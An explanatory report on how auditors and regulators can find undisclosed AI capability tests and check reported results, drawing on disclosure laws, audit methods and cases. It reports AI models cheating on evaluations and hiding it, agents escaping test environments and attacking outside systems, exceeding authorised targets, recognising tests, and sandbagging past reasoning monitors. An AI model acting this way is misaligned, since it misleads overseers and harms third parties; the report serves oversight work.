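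Besides government inspectors and auditors hired by the developer, Stein and colleagues describe private auditors appointed by a public body, which is close to what the Gujarat experiment created. This arrangement could suit an audit for Tarn's missing test. Comparing a report with internal records is ordinary audit work that a private firm can do. But the records may describe how to carry out a cyberattack, so Stein and colleagues' first step rules out an auditor that Tarn picks. A state agency could appoint the firm, pay it from a levy on all developers, give its staff security clearance, and have government experts repeat a random share of its checks.

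## How to find capability tests a developer did not disclose

Even an auditor that Tarn didn't choose and can't fire will miss the hidden cyberattack test if it reads only what Tarn hands over. It has to look for traces of the test elsewhere. It also has to know which tests Tarn was required to report, because developers can legally keep many tests private.

### Which tests a developer must report

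SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, requires a large developer releasing a new or substantially modified model to publish results only from catastrophic-risk assessments carried out under its own safety framework, and summaries are enough. A frontier developer with annual revenue of $500 million or less has to publish only basic facts, such as the release date and the intended uses.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without human supervision, or a model that escapes control. So Tarn does not have to disclose a test of whether its model gives poor medical advice. It can also leave individual scores out of a summary and redact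 trade secrets or details that would endanger security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A later inspector could compare that text with the published version, but the comparison would not reveal a test that Tarn never mentioned.

Tarn doesn't have to publish anything about a model it uses only internally, but it must send the state quarterly summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments of such models. The summaries must include assessments done outside the framework, so Tarn can't leave out a test by calling it exploratory research. But outsiders can't check whether Tarn has complied, because the summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

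SB 53 also forbids Tarn from publishing materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Tarn writes that its model showed no serious ability to plan cyberattacks, the hidden test could make that statement a violation even if the test fell outside the framework.

New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, imposes nearly the same disclosure duties as California's law. One difference is that a developer in California can choose a reasonable schedule other than quarterly for its summaries on internal use, while in New York the state must agree to the change.

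In the EU, developers that sign the Code of Practice report to the AI Office on how they have assessed and reduced risks, and EU confidentiality rules protect what they send. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires them to carry out a full risk assessment at least before putting a model on the market. They also run lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points they choose, such as a certain amount of training. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that developers that don't sign must still evaluate their most advanced models because the AI Act itself requires it.

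An auditor can use the trigger points to spot missing tests. If Tarn's framework promises a test after every month of training, a model that trained for six months should have six tests. If Tarn lists only five, the auditor can ask about the missing one without any inside information.

### Four ways to leave something out

An incomplete report can come about in different ways, and each leaves different evidence.

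| What happened | What Tarn's report contains | Where an auditor might find the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden test | No mention of the test | Computing logs, invoices, employees |
| Hidden result | The test, without its score | The test's output files |
| Selectively reported series | One result out of several | Records of every run and every model version |
| Unnoticed consequence | Everything Tarn knows | Network traffic, complaints from outsiders |

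A hidden result is the easiest to pursue, because the auditor knows which test to ask about. Selective reporting is harder to notice, since every published number can be correct. Suppose Tarn considers its model safe if it solves fewer than 40 percent of a set of 20 hacking tasks, and the model solves half of such tasks on average. A single run has a 13 percent chance of scoring below 40 percent. If Tarn does ten runs, with different tasks each time, there is a 76 percent chance that at least one scores below 40 percent, and Tarn can publish only that run.

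Developers advertising their products have the opposite incentive and want the highest score. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine a public ranking. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that a few large companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models on the site and could choose which scores to publish. The researchers identified 27 private versions that Meta tested in the months before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025.

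The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model, and their scores differed by 17 points. If chance typically moves a score by about 10 points, the best of 27 identical versions will on average score about 20 points too high. Real versions also differ in quality, and trying many to find a better one is ordinary product development. But a reader who sees only one score can't tell how much of it is luck.

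To find the private versions, the researchers repeatedly asked anonymous models on the site which company had made them. Models sometimes answer wrongly, so the count could be off. But the method could reveal versions that never appeared in the ranking, because the researchers questioned the models running on the site.

The site's operators had already tightened their policy in April 2025, after it emerged that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 in the ranking that differed from the one it released. They disputed parts of the researchers' analysis and said every company was free to test unreleased models. They agreed to change how the site picks models for comparison but refused to publish scores for unreleased versions, arguing that outsiders couldn't check scores for models they couldn't use. Readers could therefore be more confident that a ranked model was the released one, but they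 still couldn't see how many others the company had tried.

### Tests that went wrong without anyone noticing

A developer can also fail to disclose something because it doesn't know about it. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during cybersecurity tests the company had set up wrongly. The problem dated back to April, so Anthropic could have listed all the tests that spring and still have left out the break-ins.

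OpenAI similarly says it learned that it had lost control of its agents in the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had left the test environment. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the attorney general's office also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on the allegations.

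A developer that discovers a break-in during a test may not have to report it. The "critical safety incidents" in California's SB 53 involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in at three companies that caused no harm on that scale would probably count only if the model had also deceived its developer in this way. New York uses the same definition but requires a report within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which leaves less room for argument about when the developer "discovered" it. Neither state's deadline starts until someone notices the incident.

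An auditor would have to examine the traffic leaving the test environment to catch such a failure. A sealed test should make no connections to outside systems, so any connection would need an explanation.

### The completeness test

When financial auditors suspect that a company has left debts out of its books, they start with suppliers' invoices and bank statements and check whether each debt appears in the books. This standard method is called a completeness test. Checking in the other direction, from the books to the invoices, shows whether the recorded debts are real.

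An auditor looking for Tarn's missing test can start from records that Tarn keeps for other reasons:

- Computing-job logs show which programs ran on which machines, because teams share expensive chips and someone has to divide the time and cost.
- Model-access logs show who used each version of the model and when, because Tarn wants to prevent theft.
- Contractors' invoices show payments to outside testers, because the contractors want their money.
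- Code repositories contain the test programs and their past versions, because engineers need to work on the same files.

Suppose the computing logs show 400 capability tests over two years, and Tarn has declared 388 of them. An auditor who picks 50 of the 400 log entries at random and looks for each one in the declared list has about an 80 percent chance of picking at least one of the 12 undeclared tests. The exact chance is

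1 − (350/400 × 349/399 × … × 339/389) = 0.80

Each of the 12 fractions is the chance that one more undeclared test stays out of the sample, given that the earlier ones did.

If the same auditor picks 50 entries from the declared list and checks them against the logs, the chance of finding an undeclared test is zero. Checking all 388 entries wouldn't help, because no undeclared test is on that list. Yet checking the 50 entries takes the auditor just as much work as before, and the auditor can truthfully report that every test examined was in order.

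The next table shows the chance of finding at least one undeclared test for other sample sizes and numbers of missing tests.

| Log entries traced | 12 undeclared | 3 undeclared | 1 undeclared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 54% | 18% | 6% |
| 50 | 80% | 33% | 13% |
| 100 | 97% | 58% | 25% |
| 200 | More than 99% | 88% | 50% |

Even if all 50 entries are on the declared list, the auditor can't rule out with 95 percent confidence that as many as 21 of the 400 tests are undeclared. But tracing takes little effort once the logs are in a usable form, so an auditor may be able to have software trace all 400.

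A real computing log records jobs, and one capability test may take dozens of jobs, some of which crash and run again. Someone has to decide which jobs belong to capability tests, and Tarn may say that a suspicious job was only debugging. If Tarn declared a tenth of its tests under names that differ from those in the log, a sample of 50 tests would contain about five that only look undisclosed and, on average, 1.5 that really are. The auditor would have to open the output files to tell them apart.

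The logs can also be incomplete. If Tarn had a contractor run the cyberattack test on the contractor's own machines, Tarn's computing log would not show it. The model-access log might still show the contractor using the model, and the finance department would have an invoice. Checking several records makes concealment harder because different departments keep them, and Tarn would have to alter them all consistently. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to computing allocation, governance records and staff, but an audit at their lowest assurance level wouldn't provide enough records for this check.

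### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, international nuclear inspectors mostly checked what countries had declared. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required it to declare its nuclear material and banned it from building nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked the declared material, mainly reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad, and found it in order.

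After the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave the agency much wider powers to search Iraq. Inspectors then uncovered a large secret program to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that earlier inspectors hadn't visited.

The earlier inspections had been largely right about the material Iraq had declared. Inspectors had gone to agreed points at declared sites and compared what they found with Iraq's accounts. The agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never done so to look for undeclared activity and had little information about where to look.

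In 1997 the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their existing agreements. A country that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make certain equipment, exports of that equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit such places, usually with 24 hours' notice but sometimes with only two hours', and wipe surfaces to collect particles for analysis. They can also compare the declarations with satellite images and with what other countries report selling.

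In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the agency's laboratory analysis of samples suggested that it had done so several times. When the agency asked in 1993 to inspect two sites where it suspected undeclared waste, North Korea refused, and the inspectors couldn't make it explain the inconsistency.

An AI regulator could copy the wider declarations by having developers list their tests and every computing cluster, testing contractor and internal model version. A cluster with no declared tests, or a contractor with invoices but no reports, would then stand out. Physical traces are harder to copy, because uranium leaves particles that are very difficult to clean away, while a capability test mostly leaves digital records on systems the developer controls.

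### Records that are harder to change

Several proposals would make those digital records more reliable. Under one, Tarn would enter every capability test in a confidential register before running it, and would later have to supply a result or explain why there was none. This would expose hidden tests and selective reporting, because ten runs would have ten entries.

Medical researchers register their trials for the same reason. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Kaplan and Irvin examined large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main measure of success in advance. Other things about the trials had also changed, but the drop suggests that researchers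 could previously choose the measure that looked best.

AI tests are much quicker and cheaper to run than medical trials, which makes registration easier to evade. Tarn could run a test privately, look at the score, and register the test only if the score was harmless. It could also register thousands of vague entries and hide the important ones among them. If the testing software automatically created an entry whenever a test started, that would prevent careless omissions, but Tarn could still deliberately run a test with other software.

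A tamper-evident log reveals changes to entries after someone has made them. The software computes a short code, called a hash, from each entry and the hash before it. If Tarn deletes entry 212, every later hash changes, and the last one no longer matches the regulator's copy. If Tarn sends the regulator the latest hash every hour, it has at most an hour to rewrite an entry undetected. The method can't show that Tarn logged every test.

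Records of computing use can reveal activity missing from the log. An auditor adds up the chip-hours of all recorded jobs and compares the total with the chip-hours the machines delivered. Suppose Tarn's chips ran for a million hours in a quarter and its recorded jobs account for 990,000. A secret training run would probably leave a gap larger than 10,000 hours. But a 500-hour cyberattack test would be only a twentieth of the gap, and crashes and maintenance could easily explain all 10,000 hours.

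The accounts also cover only machines that the auditor knows about. Even for those machines, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) still listed how governments could monitor the computing power as an open research question. The paper mainly concerns enforcing a halt to AI development, for which finding large training runs would matter more than finding small tests.

### Planted omissions and surprise requests

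Other methods test the auditor or give the developer less time to prepare. In the test described earlier, the developer plants omissions by agreement with the regulator, but this gives only a rough estimate of the auditor's detection rate. If the auditor notices eight of 20 omissions, the 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from 19 to 64 percent. Planting more omissions would narrow the interval but make the auditor more likely to realize it was being tested.

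A regulator could also check Tarn's logs by secretly commissioning an outside laboratory to run 20 tests on Tarn's model, then seeing whether all 20 appear in the access log that Tarn gives the auditor. If three were missing, the log would be unreliable. Tarn might still leave out its own secret tests even if all 20 appeared, because this check only shows how well Tarn records tests run by outsiders.

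The auditor might make a surprise request at 9 a.m. for all job records from one randomly chosen day, due by noon. Tarn would have little time to delete entries or invent an innocent purpose for them, but it could have removed an embarrassing entry months earlier. A company may also have an honest reason for delay, such as having to remove customers' data first.

Requests are useful only if the company answers them. California says in its lawsuit that OpenAI responded to subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and published a detailed technical report on the attack.

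### What employees know

Someone at Tarn ran the hidden test, and several colleagues probably saw the result. An auditor can interview employees separately, ask each one which tests took place in March, and compare their answers with each other and with Tarn's declared list.

Suppose five of the 100 people on Tarn's testing teams know about the hidden test, and the auditor interviews ten of the 100 at random. The auditor has a 42 percent chance of interviewing at least one of the five. If each of the five has a 50 percent chance of mentioning the test when interviewed, the auditor has a 23 percent chance of hearing about it. If fear of dismissal lowers each person's chance of mentioning it to 10 percent, the auditor's chance falls to 5 percent. Managers can also coach employees or sit in on the interviews, and people forget tests that seemed routine.

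Employees can come forward on their own, and SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. If an employee shows that such a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the company has done in response. Other employees who report violations can rely on California's general whistleblower law.

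SB 53's protection depends on whom the employee tells. The law lists the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not outside evaluators such as METR. An engineer who told an embedded evaluator about Tarn's missing test would therefore have less protection under this law than one who told the attorney general, even though the evaluator might understand the test better.

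New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers. The experts who led drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter warned that existing legal protections were limited. They recommended that the AI Office open its own channel where people could report on AI and communicate anonymously.

Whistleblowing can also fail to reveal a hidden test because only someone who knows about both the test and the published report can notice the omission. The engineer who ran the test may never read the report, and the person who wrote the report may never have heard of the test.

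### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, three safety researchers publicly disputed OpenAI's reasons for their recent dismissal. Tomek Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on the attack. Jasmine Wang had campaigned for slower development of the most advanced AI.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, gives the fullest account. OpenAI was investigating a press leak about the design of its Astra model. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt is an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help examine the logs of the attack. He denies leaking confidential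 information to reporters, and all three researchers say they never gave any to outsiders.

Korbak says OpenAI told him, without putting anything in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations. He also says OpenAI had authorized him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt. OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. The three believe the stated reasons were pretexts.

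OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter, according to a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It also said Signal wasn't an approved channel, but using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

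Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. A company that suspects a leak of its most valuable designs has good reason to investigate, and disappearing messages make it hard to find out what someone shared. But Korbak says many people in Silicon Valley consider such messages basic security. No public information suggests the three had revealed a hidden capability test.

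The dispute could still make hidden tests harder to find. According to the researchers, former colleagues say they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. Employees who hear about the dismissals may become more careful even if OpenAI was justified. OpenAI has continued to work with outside evaluators, including METR.

On October 29, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI asking it to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. Citing The New York Times, they also wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If that is right, an auditor who interviewed those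 two employees in the spring could have learned about the weakness before the attack.

According to the subheading of *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. That overstates their control over incidents with outside victims, such as Hugging Face, but is closer to the truth for capability tests that only employees know about.

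Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how employees may deal with auditors. Anthropic has adopted one for METR's embedded team. Anthropic's employees should share information with METR except in categories the company considers especially likely to leak, such as the design of its models. Under a rule like that, an engineer at Tarn could tell an evaluator that a test had taken place and what it showed, and would know which technical details to leave out.

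## How to check that reported test results are true

Suppose the auditor has a complete list of Tarn's capability tests. In one entry, Tarn reports that the model solved 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks, well below the 40 percent at which Tarn considers a model dangerous. That figure could still be wrong. Tarn might have tested a different model, misreported the score, or put so little effort into the test that the model did badly.

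### Checking that it is the same model

The auditor first needs to know whether the model Tarn supplies for testing is the one its customers use. A model is stored as a file, so the auditor can compare a hash of the file under test with a hash of the file on the servers that answer customers. If the hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical. An outsider who can only send the model questions can't make this comparison, because it requires access to both files.

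Identical files can still behave differently, because Tarn may run them with different instructions, filters and tools. Different hashes don't prove deception either, because companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and that changes the hash.

An auditor without the files can compare the supplied model with the public product by sending both the same requests, using an account Tarn doesn't recognise for the public product. If the supplied model refuses 90 percent of requests for help with a cyberattack and the public product refuses 70 percent, 100 requests to each will usually reveal the difference. If the public product refuses 85 percent, the auditor needs about 700 requests to each for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Matching results show only that the two behave alike on the requests tested.

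A model's name does not identify which version was tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, warns that the scores it gives for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores published at launch. If developers published a hash beside each score, readers could tell which version produced it.

### Repeating a sample of tests

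Next, the auditor picks some of the reported tests at random and reruns them. If ten of Tarn's 200 reported results are false, an auditor who reruns 20 tests has a 66 percent chance of including at least one of the false results. The auditor needs the original tasks, settings, tools and scoring rules, and enough computing power to rerun the tests.

Models don't give the same answer every time, so a repeated test rarely produces the same score. If Tarn's model solves 20 percent of hacking tasks, it will solve ten in 50 attempts on average, but 14 would not be surprising. An auditor who objects only to 16 or more will wrongly accuse an honest developer about 3 percent of the time. If the model really solves 30 percent, that auditor will object only 43 percent of the time. With 200 attempts and a similar standard of proof, the chance of catching this rises above 90 percent.

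A match shows that Tarn's test gives the result Tarn reported, but the test may be faulty. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a test of how models handle medical questions, because it had set up the earlier runs wrongly. An auditor who copied the faulty setup would probably have confirmed the wrong scores.

### How the scoring of cheating changed a result

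Two auditors can also get very different results from the same test because they score it differently. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. But Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it submitted programs designed to reveal the hidden tests used for grading.

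| How METR scored cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Each method of scoring attempts that involve cheating has a drawback. Counting them as failures can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with solving a problem it avoided. When METR excluded them, it had no data for several of the longest tasks.

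METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models, based on long-term trends and the results OpenAI had shared from its own runs of other tests. METR also notes that OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information, and says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

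Models other than Sol also cheat. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it checked tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests. The models didn't reliably admit this when asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

Auditors need both the scores and the transcripts, which are the full record of what the model did in each attempt. AISI uses another AI model to search the transcripts for cheating and also has people read them. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, says it has built a tool to search transcripts of its past evaluations. AI searches and human readers can both miss cheating, especially if models get better at hiding it.

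### Checking that the developer tried hard enough

The third check is to vary the model's instructions, tools and time to see whether its score rises. Drawing out what a model can do is called elicitation. If Tarn gave its model no hacking tools and ten minutes per task, the 20 percent score could be accurate and still badly understate what an attacker could achieve with the model.

To check reported test results, an auditor needs more access to the model than the public has. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, suggest giving evaluators versions of the model without safety training and letting them train the model further, while ordinary users get only monitored access. When a model refuses an evaluator's requests, the evaluator doesn't learn what it could do for someone who got past the refusals.

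AISI tests models without the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity. AISI says this reveals a model's underlying capabilities but doesn't reflect the version available to the public. Testing with or without the filters is legitimate, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a release needs to know which set-up produced a result.

The time limit can matter just as much. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong defences and no deliberately planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that GPT-6 Astra took over the network's research systems in every completed run. Half of those runs took more than 42 hours, so most would have counted as failures under a one-day limit. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing.

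*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, had found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular and AISI used different targets, so their results don't necessarily conflict. AISI's network lacked human defenders, had one Windows security feature turned off, and contained a router error that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Those conditions made the attack easier, so a high score can overstate a model's danger, just as weak elicitation can understate it.

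If an auditor tries many set-ups and none does much better than Tarn's, Tarn probably made a reasonable effort. If one does better, the auditor should run it again on fresh tasks, because the best of many scores is partly luck. Barnett and Thiergart think developers could justify a claim of adequate elicitation when the danger is misuse by people, since evaluators can be given better tools than attackers have. They don't yet see a way to justify it when the danger is a model acting on its own, because evaluators would have to get close to the best the model can do, and the model might deliberately do badly.

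### Comparing the results

The last check compares the auditor's results with the declared ones. If Tarn declared 20 percent and the auditor gets 45, the auditor should run the test again with exactly Tarn's set-up. If that gives about 20 percent, Tarn reported truthfully but tested weakly, and the auditor can change one condition at a time, such as the time limit or the tools, to find out which ones matter. If it gives 45 again, either the declared result is wrong or the auditor has a different model. The check only works if Tarn recorded its set-up in enough detail for someone else to copy it.

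Results from similar-sounding tests can rank models in opposite orders. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face attack, in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and might attack targets it has no permission to touch. Without the public product's safeguards, Sol went beyond its authorised targets 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. AISI ran a simulation in which a model could attack a software supply chain by tampering with code that other programs rely on. Astra completed such an attack without authorisation in 29.2 percent of runs and Sol in 6.3 percent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

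Both sets of results could be correct. The tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave, and Astra may be more capable of completing the harder attack. AISI's set-up may also have mattered. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope.

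OpenAI added a caution to its report on September 9, saying that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. A reader who saw only that OpenAI had found zero failures might have concluded that Astra stays within its limits everywhere.

### How Volkswagen passed its tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official American emissions tests for years while exceeding the limits on the road. In these tests, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions in ordinary driving.

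The engineers put portable measuring equipment in two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them on roads in California. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so the equipment and the roads were unlikely to be the cause of the high readings. Yet both Volkswagens passed the standard test on the rollers.

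After the engineers published their results in 2014, California's air regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked Volkswagen to explain them. The company blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update. California tested the updated cars and still found high emissions on the road. When it kept repeating one phase of the standard test in the laboratory, emissions rose as the car ran. The regulators then refused to approve the next year's models, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software could detect a test.

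According to the EPA's notice of violation, the software tracked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the official test, the software turned the car's emission controls fully on. In normal driving, it made them less effective.

The engineers caught this by measuring the cars in conditions that the software didn't treat as a test. Identity checks and repeat tests would have missed it, because the cars in the laboratory were the same as those on the road and passed every time. The engineers needed only cars and a way to measure their emissions, not Volkswagen's cooperation or its code.

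### Models that recognise a test

AI models can also behave differently when they detect signs of a test, even if nobody at the company intended it. Test tasks often contain clues, such as made-up company names or a network with no real users. A model may have learned in training that certain behaviour gets a better score, and then behave that way whenever a task looks like a test.

It is difficult to hide clues about who is running a test. In April 2026, researchers at AISI ran an AI agent in a sealed environment after trying to remove anything that would identify them. According to AISI, the agent still worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator.

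Recent models show more signs of recognising tests. METR observed that Sol had substantial awareness of its situation, including reasoning about the test environment. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, quotes OpenAI as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. The published evidence mostly covers what evaluators can see, so a model that recognised a test without writing anything about it might not be counted.

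A model that suspects a test might behave unusually well, or it might attack a target it would leave alone if it believed the target was real. AISI names this as the main limitation of its supply-chain simulation, so the 29.2 percent could overestimate or underestimate what Astra would do outside the simulation.

A model could also deliberately score badly on a test of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI reports that when it instructed Astra to do this and avoid detection, Astra could do so without alerting the systems that monitor its reasoning. Because Astra was following instructions, this result doesn't show that it does so on its own.

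Good results can be hard to interpret. METR took some comfort from Sol's open cheating, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more worrying behaviour. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, because the model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour.

The closest equivalent of Volkswagen's road test is to watch the model in real use. OpenAI partly did this when it compared its models on a simulation built from more than 54,000 tasks in Codex, its coding tool. Tasks taken from real work should give models fewer clues that they are being tested than invented tasks do. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. An outside auditor would need records of real use, probably with customers' data removed. METR says that evaluators also need deep access to the company's internal systems to determine whether models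 are evading the monitors.

Auditors can also run the same task with and without obvious signs that it is a test. If Tarn's model misbehaves in 2 percent of the runs with the signs and 20 percent of the runs without them, the declared result is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. If the two rates match, the signs made no difference, though the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

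### When tests fall behind the danger

Even accurate tests can miss a danger more severe than any they were designed to detect. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how this could happen. The same researchers used an earlier model to warn against paying auditors bounties.

The model places all dangerous capabilities on a single scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in the examples. It has three main inputs: the AI system's true level of danger, which rises over time; the threshold at which the danger becomes unacceptable; and the sensitivity of the tests at each level. Evaluators estimate the danger as the highest level at which any test finds it. The model assumes there are no false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

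The chance that the tests fail to reveal that a system has crossed the threshold is

exp(−area under the sensitivity curve between the threshold and the system's true level)

If sensitivity is the same at every level, the area is the sensitivity multiplied by the number of levels the system is past the threshold. With a sensitivity of 0.5 and a system two levels past the threshold, the tests miss the crossing with probability e⁻¹, or 37 percent. With a sensitivity of 2, that probability falls to e⁻⁴, or 2 percent.

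The table shows what happens when the threshold is at level 5 and the danger rises to level 10. One step of delay is the time the danger takes to rise by one level.

| Sensitivity of the tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay when detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 at every level | Close to zero | 0.5 steps |
| 0.5 at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps |
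| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | About 40% | 1.3 steps |

Weak tests that stop working just above the threshold miss the crossing 40 percent of the time. The average delay is shorter in the last row than in the second only because it leaves out crossings that nobody detects. If the threshold lies above the level where testing drops off, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80 percent.

Bova and colleagues then consider what happens when competition leads developers to spend less on new tests. The early tests keep the estimate accurate for a while, which hides the problem. Once AI systems outgrow those tests, the true danger keeps rising and the estimate falls further behind. Regulators could take the flat results as a sign that the danger has levelled off. By the time they start paying for better tests, they have to build them faster and with less information about which dangers to test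 for.

Spending all the money on tests just above the current capability estimate also fails, because capabilities can suddenly jump beyond the range those tests measure. If all of it goes to testing for a distant threshold, evaluators can't detect the danger as it approaches. The researchers recommend dividing the money between the two.

This analysis is theoretical, and its numbers are illustrations. Bova and colleagues say that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and that it is hard to work out real sensitivities from published evaluations. Danger may also not fit on one scale, since an AI model could be excellent at hacking and poor at biology. But the analysis shows why an auditor who confirms all of Tarn's results could still miss a serious danger, since Tarn's tests may all be too easy and repeating them doesn't make them harder.

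### Scores that developers can game by mixing models

A regulator must also choose the score a developer has to reach. Singh and colleagues prove that some requirements can't reliably separate compliant developers from non-compliant ones when the regulator sees only a system's outputs and developers respond strategically.

For example, a regulator requires a system to block more than 70 percent of dangerous requests in cybersecurity and more than 70 percent in biology. Tarn has two models, and both fail:

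| System | Cyber requests blocked | Biology requests blocked | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Model B | 55% | 95% | 75% |
| Each request sent to A or B by coin toss | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Tarn passes by tossing a coin to choose which model handles each request, without improving either model. The mixed system does block 75 percent of requests in each subject, which is arguably a reason to pass it. But if each model always treats the same request the same way, the mixture is at least as weak as A alone against a persistent user. A user with a biology request that only A would answer can keep asking until the coin sends it to A, which happens within five tries 97 percent of the time.

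The regulator can't reject the mixture without also rejecting a single model that blocks 75 percent in both subjects, because their test results look the same.

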